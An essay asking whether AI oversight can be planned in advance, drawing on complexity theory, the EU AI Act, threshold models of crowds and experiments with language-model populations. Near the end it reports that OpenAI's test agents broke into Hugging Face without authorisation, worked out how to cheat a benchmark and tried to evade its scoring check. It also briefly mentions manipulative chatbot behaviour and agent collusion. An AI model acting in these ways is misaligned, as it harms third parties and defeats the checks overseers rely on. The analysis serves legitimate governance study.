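# Complex adaptive systems and AI governance: can AI oversight be planned in advance?

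## What complex adaptive systems are, and the argument against planned control

A complex adaptive system consists of many interacting parts that adjust their behaviour to one another and to their surroundings, with no single part directing the whole. Markets, ecosystems and cities are the standard examples. Physicists, biologists and social scientists have studied such systems for decades, and some legal scholars and computer scientists now count artificial intelligence (AI), together with the societies that use it, among them. Regulators of a risky technology usually try to identify the dangers beforehand and then require controls against them. The complexity argument is that this approach, called planned control here, will fail for AI because AI systems and their users form complex adaptive systems.

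### What "complex" and "adaptive" mean

Writers on AI governance still borrow Herbert Simon's definition of "complex". In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) applied the word to any system "made up of a large number of parts that interact in a nonsimple way". Even someone who knew every part and every law of interaction would find it difficult to infer how the whole behaves. Simon meant a practical difficulty: a scientist could believe that the parts explain everything in principle and still have to study the whole in practice. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) reprints his definition in a box near the start. Emergence is the usual word for a pattern in the whole that is in none of the parts and is hard to infer from studying the parts separately.

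Simon's definition covers both a turbulent river and a stock market, but the market differs in that its parts change what they do. In *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems*, John Holland (2006) reserved the term "complex adaptive systems" for systems whose components, which he called agents, "interact and adapt or learn". For questions of oversight, an agent is anything that acts on its own observations and goals, such as a person, a firm, or an AI system that uses tools. Holland's agents all act at once, send signals to one another, and respond to the signals they receive. Each agent can recombine its routines to handle a new situation, and the routines change with experience, usually in ways that improve the agent's performance. In an earlier passage, quoted in Inhabiting the Anthropocene's *Hidden order* (2014), Holland says that these systems hold together under change "without central direction".

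In social systems, people also react to what they expect others to do. Miller and Page (2007) argue in *Complex Adaptive Systems* that these systems become complex so quickly mainly because each agent has to predict what the others will predict.

Nobody has a sharp test for whether something is a complex adaptive system. Miller and Page call the step from "adaptive" to "complex adaptive" an open question and fall back on a judge's remark about obscenity, that he knew it when he saw it. Holland was untroubled, since biology advances without a sharp definition of "species". That is reasonable for a science, but the lack of a definition is more of a problem for an argument about regulation that starts from the premise that certain things are complex adaptive systems.

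### A jet engine and a city's traffic

A complicated system also has many parts, but analysing the parts and how they fit together is enough to work out its behaviour. *Managing the Complicated vs. the Complex*, Kamensky's 2011 piece for public managers, uses an aircraft engine as an example. An engineer can model how each component acts on the next, and if the engine is built correctly, the results are predictable and repeatable. Kamensky's example of a complex problem is urban traffic congestion.

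When somebody intervenes in a complex adaptive system, its parts change their behaviour in response, which the parts of a turbine do not do. Suppose a city widens a crowded motorway. Congestion eases at first, but quicker journeys make driving more attractive, so people buy more cars and drive more until the traffic returns, as OECD's *Understanding spatial dynamics* explains. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, measured the effect in US cities and found that distance driven rises in proportion to the length of interstate lanes. The extra driving came from existing residents, commercial traffic and people moving in.

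The line between complicated and complex systems can be drawn in more than one place. Miller and Page remove a part and see how far the damage spreads, so a car is less complicated without a seat and less complex without its timing belt. By that test a jet engine is complex as well. For oversight, it is more useful to ask whether anyone can work out the whole from the parts, and by that standard the engine is only complicated. People can also move a system across the line. Dave Snowden, a management theorist who works with the same distinction, points out in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 11* that human beings have learned to make traffic management and operating theatres highly predictable. Traffic lights, lanes and licences do much to make traffic predictable. So calling a system complex describes it under its present arrangements, which are partly a matter of choice.

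### Planning controls and correcting them

Planned control follows fixed steps. Someone lists the risks, estimates how likely and serious each one is, sets controls for those that matter, and checks that the people responsible have complied. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) treats this as the main way firms comply with regulation, which requires them to run a governance process to identify risks and put controls in place.

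The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, is an example of control planned in advance. Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, or if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. In both cases the classification depends on the system's intended purpose, according to Datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, so it is made before anybody has watched the system at work. Software meant to assess a person's creditworthiness is on the list, for example, while software for detecting financial fraud is not, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Two products could share one underlying model and land in different classes. The European Commission was also legally required to publish worked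 examples of high-risk and other uses by 2 February 2026, but missed the deadline, as Hyperight's *European Commission Misses Legal Deadline for AI Act Classification Guidelines* reported.

Like most statutes, the AI Act is only partly planned control. Kolt and colleagues point to its provisions for monitoring high-risk systems and reporting incidents after release, and to its mechanisms for amending the list of high-risk uses. The Act has also changed since its adoption. The first formal amendments came into force in July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They moved the start of the Annex III duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), and Mayer Brown (2026) gives 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. But the stated reasons for the amendments were regulatory burden and difficulties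 of implementation. The main high-risk duties had not yet started to apply, so there was no evidence of how well they worked. Kolt and colleagues also find it unclear what information would lead the EU to add a use to the list or remove one.

A thermostat controls a room's temperature by reading it and switching a heater on or off, without a weather forecast. Each reading triggers an action, and the action changes the next reading. This is a feedback loop, a chain of effects that returns to its starting point and strengthens or weakens the original change. The thermostat's loop weakens it.

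Honeybees regulate the temperature of their hive with nobody in charge, and Miller and Page use them to show how this can go wrong. Cold bees huddle and buzz to warm the hive, and hot bees spread out and fan. When all the bees are genetically alike in this trait, they start huddling at the same temperature, overheat the hive, and then all scatter and cool it too much. In a genetically diverse hive, a few bees respond first and a few more join in if the cold persists, which keeps the temperature steady. LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues warn policymakers more generally in *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI* that corrective feedback can be strong enough to overshoot.

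### Three things that might be complex adaptive systems

People apply the complexity argument to systems of very different sizes, the smallest of which is a single AI model. A language model contains billions of numerical settings, which training adjusts together. Kolt and colleagues note that training error falls along a regular curve as developers increase data, computing power and model size, but that it remains hard to predict which tasks the model will be able to perform. The word "adaptive" is an awkward fit for a single model, since a typical model's settings stay fixed after training.

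The next larger system is a population of interacting AI agents, programs that trade, negotiate or hand work to one another. Even if each agent passes its own tests, their interactions may cause problems. Kolt and colleagues worry about autonomous agents in financial markets. They also worry about many products relying on one foundation model (a large general-purpose model that firms adapt to many uses), because those products may then all fail at once. A market full of agents built on the same model resembles the hive of identical bees, but only loosely.

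*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) focuses on the society that uses AI. It argues that discrimination and market distortion often arise from the interaction between models, data practices, institutional incentives and users' behaviour, when none of these is a problem in isolation. Kolt and colleagues give the example of house prices, where an algorithm's estimate can influence what a house sells for, and the sale price then feeds into the next estimate.

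*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) classes both AI systems and the societies around them as complex systems, but evidence about one proves little about the other. For example, a demonstration that trading agents destabilise a simulated market would not show that a model's internal workings are hard to analyse. The prospects for planning also differ, because a laboratory can repeat the same test on a model many times before release, which is impossible with a whole society.

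### The argument, premise by premise

The parts of the complexity argument are scattered over this literature. Put in order, they run as follows.

1. The things to be governed are complex adaptive systems.
2. Tests of the parts do not settle what the whole will do.
3. The governed adapt to the controls.
4. Nobody can forecast particular outcomes more than a short way ahead.
5. Planned control needs separable parts, stable responses and forecasts.

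Conclusion: planned control will miss important failures.

If testing the parts of a system does not show how the whole will behave, a regulator cannot ensure the system is safe by approving its components one by one. If firms and users adapt, a control that works this year may not work next year. If forecasts are reliable only for a short time ahead, the list of risks will have gaps from the start. Kolt and colleagues see such a gap in the AI Act, which limits "systemic risk" to effects that are actual or "reasonably foreseeable". In their view, the Act therefore largely ignores failures that cascade unpredictably from one system to another.

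How much premise 2 claims depends on what counts as a test of the parts. Miller and Page give a second beehive example, which is more speculative as biology. Each of a hundred bees joins an attack once enough others are attacking. In one hive every bee has a threshold of 50.5, so the whole hive attacks only if more than fifty other bees start. In the other hive the thresholds run from 1 to 100, which also average 50.5, but a single attacker sets off the bee with threshold 1, that bee sets off the next, and eventually all hundred attack. An inspector who measured only average temperament would rate the hives the same, but one who knew every threshold and the joining rule could easily compute both outcomes. Holland makes a similarly moderate claim, that adding up the parts' behaviours "does not work", so researchers must study the interactions too. A planner can accept that and test interactions.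 To refute the planner, the premise must mean that testing both the parts and their interactions is still not enough, perhaps because the agents change their rules during testing.

Simon gives a second reason for doubt in the paper from which the complexity writers take their definition. He argued that many complex systems are "nearly decomposable", using the example of a building divided into rooms, which are divided into cubicles. The building's outer walls insulate perfectly, the walls between rooms insulate well, and the partitions between cubicles hardly insulate at all. Heat passes directly only between cubicles that share a wall or partition, quickly within a room and slowly between rooms. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, each room settles to its own average within hours, almost independently of the others. Over days the rooms drift towards one temperature, and by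 then one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building. So an observer can treat the subsystems separately in the short run, and in the long run each depends on the others only in aggregate.

If AI systems and their users form weakly connected subsystems like this, a regulator can deal with one subsystem at a time, and premises 2 and 5 lose much of their force. Simon conceded that very few of the systems one could imagine have this property, but he thought it common in nature and prominent in human organisations. *Simon on complexity* (2013) objects that where small differences in starting conditions lead to large differences in outcome, an analyst may be unable to separate the subsystems' contributions. The strength of the connections between AI systems needs to be measured, though sharing a foundation model presumably makes them stronger.

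Premise 3 also has a gap, because adaptation defeats planning only when the response is itself unstable or unknown. Drivers adapt to new roads, but Duranton and Turner measured the response and found it regular. A plan that assumes drivers won't respond will fail, but a planner who knows that traffic will grow in proportion to new motorway can allow for it. Charging for roads also changes the response. City Observatory's *The Fundamental, Global Law of Road Congestion* reports a comparison by Garcia-Lopez, Pasidis and Viladecans-Marsal in which 1 per cent more highway capacity brought nearly 2 per cent more travel in cities without tolls, and 0.3 per cent more where every highway had them. For AI, somebody would have to show case by case that the response is unstable or unknown.

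Every form of oversight misses some important failures, so the argument counts against planned control only if planned control misses more of them, or worse ones, than its replacement would. LaForge and colleagues want policymakers to move away from "prediction and planning", but they also write that uncertainty is no reason to dismiss traditional regulation.

### The further step to adaptive governance

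Most people who accept the argument recommend adaptive governance, meaning rules and institutions that officials revise as evidence about their effects comes in. That recommendation needs two more premises, because the argument's five premises are only about the weakness of plans, and adaptive governance may be no better.

6. People can survive the errors from which the regulator is to learn.
7. Corrections arrive in time.

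Premise 6 is about error tolerance, the ability of a system to keep working, and to recover, when some of its parts fail. A regulator who learns from mistakes has to let some happen. That is tolerable if a shopping assistant recommends the wrong kettle. Kolt and colleagues describe a malfunctioning AI controller at a wastewater plant that releases untreated effluent, harming human health and marine life. A regulator would learn just as much from that failure, but it would do far more harm.

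The complexity writers are themselves pessimistic on premise 7. Kolt and colleagues fear that it may be too late to intervene effectively by the time anyone properly understands what AI systems can do and the consequences of using them. LaForge and colleagues call this the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's full risks become a political priority only after society relies on it too heavily to change course. They estimate that the computation used to train AI systems has doubled roughly every six months since 2010. At that rate it grows about sixteenfold in two years, and slightly more than two years passed between the adoption of the AI Act and its first amendments.

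If either premise fails, the same picture of AI supports a different policy of acting early on thin evidence. Kolt and colleagues pair adaptive rules with early intervention. Their reason comes from pandemics, where closing a border does the most good before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. The harm from delay multiplies, while the harm from early action often only adds up. This is still a kind of revision, but it depends on judging a danger in advance, which planners were supposed to be bad at.

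A regulator who has time to correct problems must also know what to correct. Holland describes this difficulty for agents in general. A chess player learns at the end of a game that she has won or lost, but has little indication of which early moves were responsible. An official is in much the same position when a harm arises from the dealings of several hundred firms. More encouragingly, Holland says that every complex adaptive system researchers have studied carefully has "lever points", where a simple intervention has a lasting and directed effect, as a vaccine has on the immune system, though he adds that there is no theory of where to find them.

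## Whether AI systems are complex adaptive systems

Premise 1 could be true of a stock market full of AI traders but false of every model those traders use. The premise is hardest to defend for a single model, because a neural network has no obvious population of agents inside it. AI safety researchers have nevertheless argued in two essays that it applies to single models.

### A single neural network

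Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued in 2022 that nobody can understand a deep learning system (a large neural network trained on data) by analysing it part by part. Like Holland, they reject adding up the parts' separate behaviours, because each part's effect depends on what the others are doing. They argue that studying the parts in pairs is not enough either, pointing out that a program that only counts short runs of words handles language far worse than a modern model, which relates each word in a passage to the others. Statistics, the usual tool when there are too many parts to follow, is also hard to apply, since much of it assumes that the parts vary independently.

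They list features that neural networks share with other complex systems. A network spreads each concept over many connections and stores it redundantly. Training determines where concepts are stored, without an engineer deciding. Larger networks acquire abilities that nobody planned. Some models also adapt, either because training continues while people use them or because they pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's request. The list also includes the regular improvement of models with size, which is an odd inclusion because regular improvement makes planning easier.

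Hendrycks and Woodside conclude that people usually can't tell from a system's structure how it will fail, and have to learn this from experience and testing. That is probably right, but the complexity argument needs more, because requiring tests of the whole model before release is still planned control. A commenter on the essay objected that analyzing a system by its parts need not mean simply adding them up. Epidemiologists simulate individual infections step by step and get useful statistical answers about a system full of feedback. Those answers are uncertain, as are all answers outside mathematics. Hendrycks and Woodside themselves accept that enough cases can establish a diffuse cause, as happened with smoking and cancer, but they add that after an existential catastrophe nobody would be left to study further cases.

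Hendrycks was an early advocate of this view as a doctoral student in Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory. In April 2023, Steinhardt argued that the usual engineering remedies of reliability, modularity and redundancy do not remove the difficulty of controlling complex adaptive systems. He counted neural networks among these systems, with the weights (the network's adjustable numerical settings) and layers as the parts that adapt.

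Steinhardt's example for reliability is a campaign that tests its message on many audiences and still provokes a counterculture. Modularity means keeping parts separate so that problems in one don't spread to the others. His example is the separation of powers in the United States, where the branches of government have adapted to one another and extended their reach. Redundancy means having spare copies. Steinhardt cites a finding that networks often learn several copies of the same function. This makes it harder to work out what each part does, because a researcher who disables one copy may see no change.

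Only the last of these is about neural networks. The other two come from culture and politics. Steinhardt says that GPT-4 produced the examples of complex systems and the reasons they are hard to control, and that he then edited them. The examples may be sound, but they show that societies are hard to control, which few planners would deny. Both essays also take maxims from the same book, *The Systems Bible* (1975), so they are closer to one argument than to two independent ones.

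Steinhardt himself raises the objection that the traders in a market and the organisms in an ecosystem each adapt, whereas the neurons in a network are simple units with no aims. The first of his two replies is that groups of neurons could form adaptive agents at a level between single neurons and the whole network. He compares such a group to a compulsion in obsessive-compulsive disorder, which produces rationalisations for itself and sometimes resists treatment. If a human brain can contain something like that, an artificial network might too. This is an argument from analogy, and he gives no example of such a subnetwork in a trained model.

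His other reply is that a model operates among users, other AI systems and the internet. Users look for prompts that make a chatbot do something new. If writing assistants make one style of prose easier to produce, that style could take over, and people could be used to it before anyone wanted to change it. I find no fault with this mechanism, but it doesn't support the original claim that AI systems are themselves complex adaptive systems. The parts that adapt here are people, so the complex adaptive system is the society that includes the model.

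Steinhardt wrote that the hardest problems, resistance to change and emergent goals, were not yet common in neural networks, though he expected them to arise. He cited Sydney as an early sign, a Microsoft chatbot that had tried to persuade a user that the year was 2022 and a journalist to leave his wife. A defect that developers can't remove is different from a goal that a system acts to keep, so the persistence of hallucinations (fluent false statements) doesn't show that AI systems resist change. Steinhardt complained in 2023 that developers had failed to get rid of hallucinations, and writers on governance still listed them as a central problem in 2025.

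Minai argues in *Bounded Alignment* (2025) that any agent with general intelligence will necessarily be an autonomous complex adaptive system. Such an agent would keep learning throughout its life, so experience could erase its "factory settings" for good behaviour. Minai contrasts these agents with language models, which he calls passive because they lack internal drives such as curiosity or self-preservation. His argument is based on what general intelligence requires, and the paper reports no observations of systems resisting changes to their goals. Researchers could test Steinhardt's forecast directly by trying to train a goal out of a model and watching whether the model acts to keep it. The result would matter for premise 3, about adaptation to controls, whether or not the model counts as a complex adaptive system.

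Much of Steinhardt's advice concerns what developers should do before release. He wants good oversight from the start of training, so that a model can't practise fooling weak evaluators, and he wants developers to consider not building some systems at all. Even someone who accepts his whole argument would therefore still have a lot to plan.

### Generative AI in an organisation

Janssen (2025), in *Responsible governance of generative AI*, treats a whole organisation that uses AI to write documents, code and recommendations as a complex adaptive system. He counts people, algorithms, data and information systems among its agents. Its environment is the society around it, including suppliers, regulators and public expectations. Projects, the organisation and society change at different speeds, and no single body has the power to govern the whole system.

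In one of Janssen's feedback loops, officials use a language model to draft policy documents, which are then added to the files that later systems draw on. After a few rounds, nobody is sure which documents a person wrote and which contain material a model made up. Janssen also describes how responsibility gets lost, because the people who buy a system and train it on the organisation's data are often not the people who use its results.

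The mapping uses too broad a definition of an agent. A dataset does not act on observations and goals, so it is not an agent in the sense that matters for oversight, and if data and software count as agents, then almost any office with a database is a complex adaptive system. Janssen also attributes the unpredictability of AI to its "self-learning nature", but a typical model stops learning once training ends. He gives better support for unpredictability when he cites evidence that the answers from nominally the same service changed substantially within a short time. Such changes affect an organisation that relies on the answers in much the same way whether the model learned or the supplier replaced it.

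Janssen's paper is conceptual. It does not test its claims or compare organisations that follow its advice with those that don't. One of its illustrations is a Dutch benefits agency that followed the letter of the law, left some people in poverty and met public outrage. The example is a good reason to look beyond legal compliance, but it would be equally good if the agency were a simple system.

Janssen takes two lessons from the theory, that nobody can engineer the behaviour of such a system and that a few simple principles are enough to guide it. The second doesn't follow from the theory, because although birds that each obey simple rules can produce an elaborate flock, a manager who wants a particular flock still has to find out which rules produce it. Janssen's seven principles, which include tracing where data came from and giving somebody in the organisation the job of opposing a project,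 are sensible enough without the comparison to flocking. He also makes two recommendations that a planner would make: reducing complexity before trying to govern it, and setting up and testing the governance in a sandbox (a closed trial environment) before putting AI into regular use.

### Does the definition exclude anything?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, suspects that complex systems thinking is "usually a trap". He debated this in writing in December 2023 with Nora Ammann of PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety, in *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)*. He says he had tried hard several times to understand papers from the field and concluded that they had no real substance. He argues that a science makes progress when its members share a method for settling disputes, as experimenters and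 mathematicians do. He could not find such a method in complex systems research, and he asked what successes the field had produced.

Ammann conceded that some work under the label is hollow and that the field had fewer visible successes than she would have predicted. But she argued that it has shared methods, mostly from physics and the mathematics of networks, and applies them across subjects. She also thought it was better at taking the environment into account. A researcher who holds the surroundings fixed to make a problem manageable may find that differences inside the system explain everything, and forget that the surroundings could not have made a difference. This is a fair warning about laboratory tests of AI, whether or not the system being tested is a complex adaptive one.

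They discussed one possible success, an index of economic complexity that its creators say predicts countries' growth far better than standard measures of governance or schooling. Habryka guessed that the comparison was rigged and that past growth would predict future growth just as well. He searched for a debunking, found a favourable article instead, and conceded that the index had more substance than he had thought. Neither checked the underlying study during the exchange, so this example is weak evidence either way.

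*On complexity science*, a post on the same forum, makes the sharpest complaint about definitions. The field's main textbook describes complex systems as networks that change together with the things they connect. The post's author thought this description fitted any dynamical system, meaning anything whose state changes over time according to rules. If so, premise 1 is true of both AI and a pendulum, and nothing about oversight follows from it.

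David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, a complexity research centre, said in a podcast interview that all complex systems "internally encode the world in which they live". He uses "complex" as short for "complex adaptive". A microbe's genome meets this criterion, as do the neurons in a brain. The criterion excludes hurricanes, which organise themselves and are hard to predict but hold no model of their surroundings. Krakauer has since written an introduction to the field, *The Complex World*, which he discusses in Brain Inspired's *How To Think Like a Complexity Scientist*.

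Krakauer's criterion would exclude some of the usual examples. Steinhardt's list of complex adaptive systems includes the Earth's climate, which seems to fail for the same reason as the hurricane. A commenter on the post doubted that encoding is what makes prediction hard. Two fluids that meet can form eddies that nobody foresees, with no thinking involved, while it is easy to predict that an employee will quit if his employer stops paying him. The objection seems right, and it matters here because premise 4 is about prediction, and a system can meet Krakauer's criterion and still be easy to forecast.

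Other defenders don't treat encoding as central. One commenter on the dialogue described good complexity science as the physicist's way of thinking, applied to things that physics departments tend to leave alone, such as the internet or markets. *Complex systems* (Holovatch, Kenna and Thurner, 2016) has the subtitle "physics beyond physics". This account is respectable, but it defines the field by its methods, so a regulator can't use it to decide whether a given AI system belongs to the field. *the holistic tribes* (2024), the start of a set of lecture notes on the field's history, calls that history "messy and disconnected" and leaves out most network science because it blends too well with mainstream science. By this account, some of the most usable methods do the least to distinguish the field from mainstream science.

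### Four hard cases

Ammann offered a useful test for any such model, which is to weigh the predictive power it gains against the complexity it adds. The label "complex adaptive system" is worth using when it helps someone predict something that a plainer description would have missed. The table applies Simon's, Holland's and Krakauer's definitions to four cases.

| Case | Simon: many parts, interacting in ways that are hard to trace | Holland: parts that interact and adapt | Krakauer: encodes its world |
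|---|---|---|---|
| A frozen model answering one question | Yes | No | Yes, as of its training |
| The same model with memory and tools | Yes | Only as a single agent | Yes |
| A thousand copies sharing messages | Yes | Depends on the design | Yes |
| An AI-assisted stock market | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The frozen model is complex in Simon's sense, which explains why its developers struggle to say how it reaches an answer. Calling it adaptive adds nothing, because although it can adjust its answer to examples in a question, it stays the same however many questions an examiner asks. A model in training is a better candidate for a complex adaptive system, since its weights change in response to one another. But a single training objective, chosen by the developer, drives all those changes, which is hard to reconcile with the absence of central direction expected of such a system. The frozen model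 meets Krakauer's criterion, so that criterion can't distinguish systems that respond to controls from systems that merely contain information.

An agent that keeps a file of its own notes and has tools for sending email or editing code can behave differently after a month of use, even if the underlying model is the same. Tests before release covered the agent with an empty file. This is a problem for a regulator who certifies a product once, though the operator can limit it by clearing the file or restricting what goes into it. Saying that the agent changes with use fully describes the problem, without calling the agent a complex adaptive system. A single adapting agent is better thought of as a possible part of such a system.

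A thousand copies of a model that exchange messages come close to Holland's picture, but whether they meet the definition in full depends on the design. If a controlling program hands out the tasks and each copy forgets every exchange, the group has central direction and no lasting adaptation, and it resembles a large piece of ordinary software. The group meets the definition in full if the copies keep notes, choose whom to deal with and divide the work among themselves. Two firms could build these two versions from the same model. The label is useful at this level because an inspector who applies it has to ask about memory, messages and who assigns the work, none of which appears in a test of the model alone. Experiments are needed to find out whether such groups do anything surprising.

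Calling a stock market a complex adaptive system explains why a rule can become less effective as traders respond to it. It doesn't explain what AI adds, because the description fit equally well when all the traders were people. Finding that out requires comparing markets with and without AI traders, or markets whose AI traders are more and less similar to one another. The same is true of the wider society that uses AI. Premise 1 is most likely to hold there, and it gives regulators good reason to expect adaptation, but the same reason applies to tax law and speed limits.

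## Emergence: why testing each agent does not settle what a group will do

Premise 2, that tests of the parts do not settle what the whole will do, could rest on either weak or strong emergence. In weak emergence, which Simon described, a pattern follows from the parts and their interactions but is hard in practice to foresee without working through them. For example, a traffic jam can drift backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. Inspecting a car would not reveal this, but a computer simulation of the drivers reproduces it. Strong emergence is the claim that some wholes have properties that would not follow even from complete knowledge of the parts and their laws. Some philosophers think consciousness is strongly emergent, and others doubt that anything is.

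The complexity argument depends only on weak emergence, because regulators have limited time and a failure does the same damage whether or not somebody could have calculated it. Strong emergence would also be an odd claim to make about AI agents, since each agent is a program and a group of them is a larger program that anyone with enough computers can run. But if running the group reveals its behaviour, a planner can do that before release, and the dispute is then over whether the trial resembles what happens afterwards. (Machine-learning researchers also use "emergence" for abilities that appear as a single model grows, which is a separate question about forecasting.)

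### One changed threshold among a hundred

The best-known example of weak emergence in a crowd comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person in his model has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does. If a hundred people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 throws a stone and the others join the riot one at a time until all hundred are taking part. If the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the first person still throws a stone, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two others to act.

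The average threshold has risen from 49.5 to 49.51. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give the general condition for a riot that everyone joins. For every whole number L from 0 to one less than the size of the group, more than L people must have a threshold of L or lower. The first crowd meets this condition because L + 1 people have a threshold of L or lower at every L. In the second crowd, only one person has a threshold of 1 or lower, but the condition requires at least two, so the riot stops with one rioter.

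The two hives had very different bees, but Granovetter's two crowds of a hundred differ by only one person. An inspector who interviewed ten people at random from either crowd would miss that person nine times out of ten, and even after meeting her would have no reason to think her important. As with the hives, only someone who knew every threshold could compute both results.

Watching the whole crowd instead of its members helps, but it can still mislead. The second crowd looks peaceful until a newcomer with threshold 1 joins, and then everybody riots. Macy and Evtushenko describe an even more misleading case, a group in which every member has a threshold of 1. All of them are eager to act, but none does because nobody has a threshold of 0 and will go first. A quiet trial run of a group of AI agents is therefore evidence about those particular agents, and one new member could change the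 result.

Granovetter's people obey their thresholds exactly, which real people don't. Macy and Evtushenko replaced the exact rule with a probability of acting,

1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L))),

where T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage of the group already acting, and m sets how closely people keep to their thresholds. With m at 0.2, people depart from the exact rule about 3 per cent of the time on average, mostly when the number acting is close to their threshold. In the second crowd, each of the two people with threshold 2 now has a 45 per cent chance of joining right after the first stone, so the riot will probably get past the gap. Macy and Evtushenko found that this small amount of randomness removed most of the unpredictability. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so groups of them may be less sensitive to one odd member than Granovetter's crowd.

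However, Macy and Evtushenko found that a little of the same randomness could set off a cascade in a group with too few instigators to start one through thresholds alone, and that such effects grow with the size of the group. If an agent acts unprompted once in a thousand opportunities on average, a tester who watches it a hundred times will probably not see it do so. But among a thousand such agents acting independently, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one acts unprompted at the first opportunity.

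### Language models choosing a name

Nobody can determine a language model's threshold by inspecting the model, so researchers have to run groups of models and observe them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) built populations from copies of one large language model (LLM), usually 24 copies at a time. At each step they picked two copies at random and asked each to choose a name from a list of single letters. If the choices matched, both copies gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each copy had a record of its own last five encounters. Its instructions did not mention a population, and its points depended only on whether it matched its partner.

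With ten letters on the list, populations of all four models tested settled on a single letter. Three of the models did so within 15 rounds, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. This was expected, because an older mathematical model of the same game produces a similar curve. But the mathematical model treats all letters alike, whereas the populations settled on some letters far more often than others.

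Testing single copies would sometimes have revealed which letter a population would favour. When the researchers offered the whole alphabet, populations chose A, and individual copies already preferred A before any encounters. But in games with only two letters, Q and M, populations leaned towards one letter even though none of the four models had shown a statistically significant preference in thousands of trials with no encounters on record.

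Ashery and colleagues traced how this happened in Llama 3.1. With an empty record, a copy chose M 50.8 per cent of the time. Averaged over the possible records, the figure was 48.7 per cent after one encounter and 56.3 per cent after two. The model treated mirror-image histories differently. A copy that had first played M against a partner's Q, and then Q against a partner's M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped in that history, a neutral copy would have chosen Q 85 per cent of the time, but the model chose it only 45 per cent of the time. As copies leaned towards M, they met more partners who played M, matched with them, and kept playing it.

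The researchers conclude that collective bias is hard to deduce from isolated agents. That is true of agents with empty records, the kind they tested for individual bias. But a single copy responds unevenly to mirror-image histories, and a tester could find this by giving one copy invented histories, with no group present. Two letters and five remembered encounters allow 4^5 = 1,024 histories, which is manageable, but ten letters allow 100^5, or ten billion. Testing single agents would still work in principle, but running the group takes far less computation.

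Ashery and colleagues also measured how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn an agreed letter. In a comparable experiment with people, the tipping point was about 25 per cent of the group. Among the language models, it ranged from 2 per cent with Llama 3 to 67 per cent with Llama 2. The Llama 3 runs used populations of 48, so 2 per cent was a single agent. The Llama 3 agents also had a shorter memory than the others, so their result is not directly comparable. But Llama 3.1 and Llama 2 had the same set-up, and Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their weaker letter with no stubborn agents.

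These percentages are not safety margins for real systems, because all the agents in a population were copies of one model, they met at random, and the letters had no meaning. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Ashery and colleagues say that their results held when they changed the prompt and the letters, but they expect that a realistic social network could change the dynamics considerably. They also found differences between successive models from one developer, which suggests that a group test would need to be repeated with each new version.

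### Failures that need more than one agent

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts harmful interactions between AI agents by what the agents are trying to achieve. Miscoordination occurs when agents want the same outcome but fail to reach it, like two oncoming drivers who swerve to the same side of the road. Conflict occurs when agents want different outcomes and do damage in pursuing them. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate at someone else's expense, for instance when pricing programs keep prices high.

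Hammond and colleagues also list seven conditions that make these failures more likely. Two are familiar from economics: unequal information and the difficulty of making believable commitments. Three concern the group's structure and history: the network connecting the agents, selection pressures that favour some kinds of agent over others, and dynamics that destabilise the group. The last two are security weaknesses that arise only among several agents, and emergent agency, in which a group behaves as though it had goals or abilities that its members lack.

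This classification gives no estimate of how often each failure happens. Collusion is the hardest of the three to test for, because colluding agents are cooperating well and would score highly on a test of teamwork.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. Two people from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and wrote a second report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

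The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of skill at breaking into software. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them from 7 July onwards. About 95 per cent of those later involved in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as similar in scale. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. Many had tasks that were probably impossible, as 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's trials. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

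All the agents fetched software from one shared store. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help there, where others could see it. Within a few hours more than fifty agents were posting messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

Most of this traffic was about cheating. The agents quickly worked out how to produce a correct answer to any task without solving it, but they held back from relying on this method. A published paper about the test had led them to expect a second check that would disqualify such answers. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI had not implemented, and they passed the mistaken belief on to newcomers.

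The agents developed a division of labour. One agent with a large computing budget sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active, and METR found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents looked for others whose budgets were nearly used up and persuaded them to run experiments that could ruin the volunteers' own tasks. Some volunteers arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after they had submitted their answers and stopped running, which would have been useless to an agent working alone.

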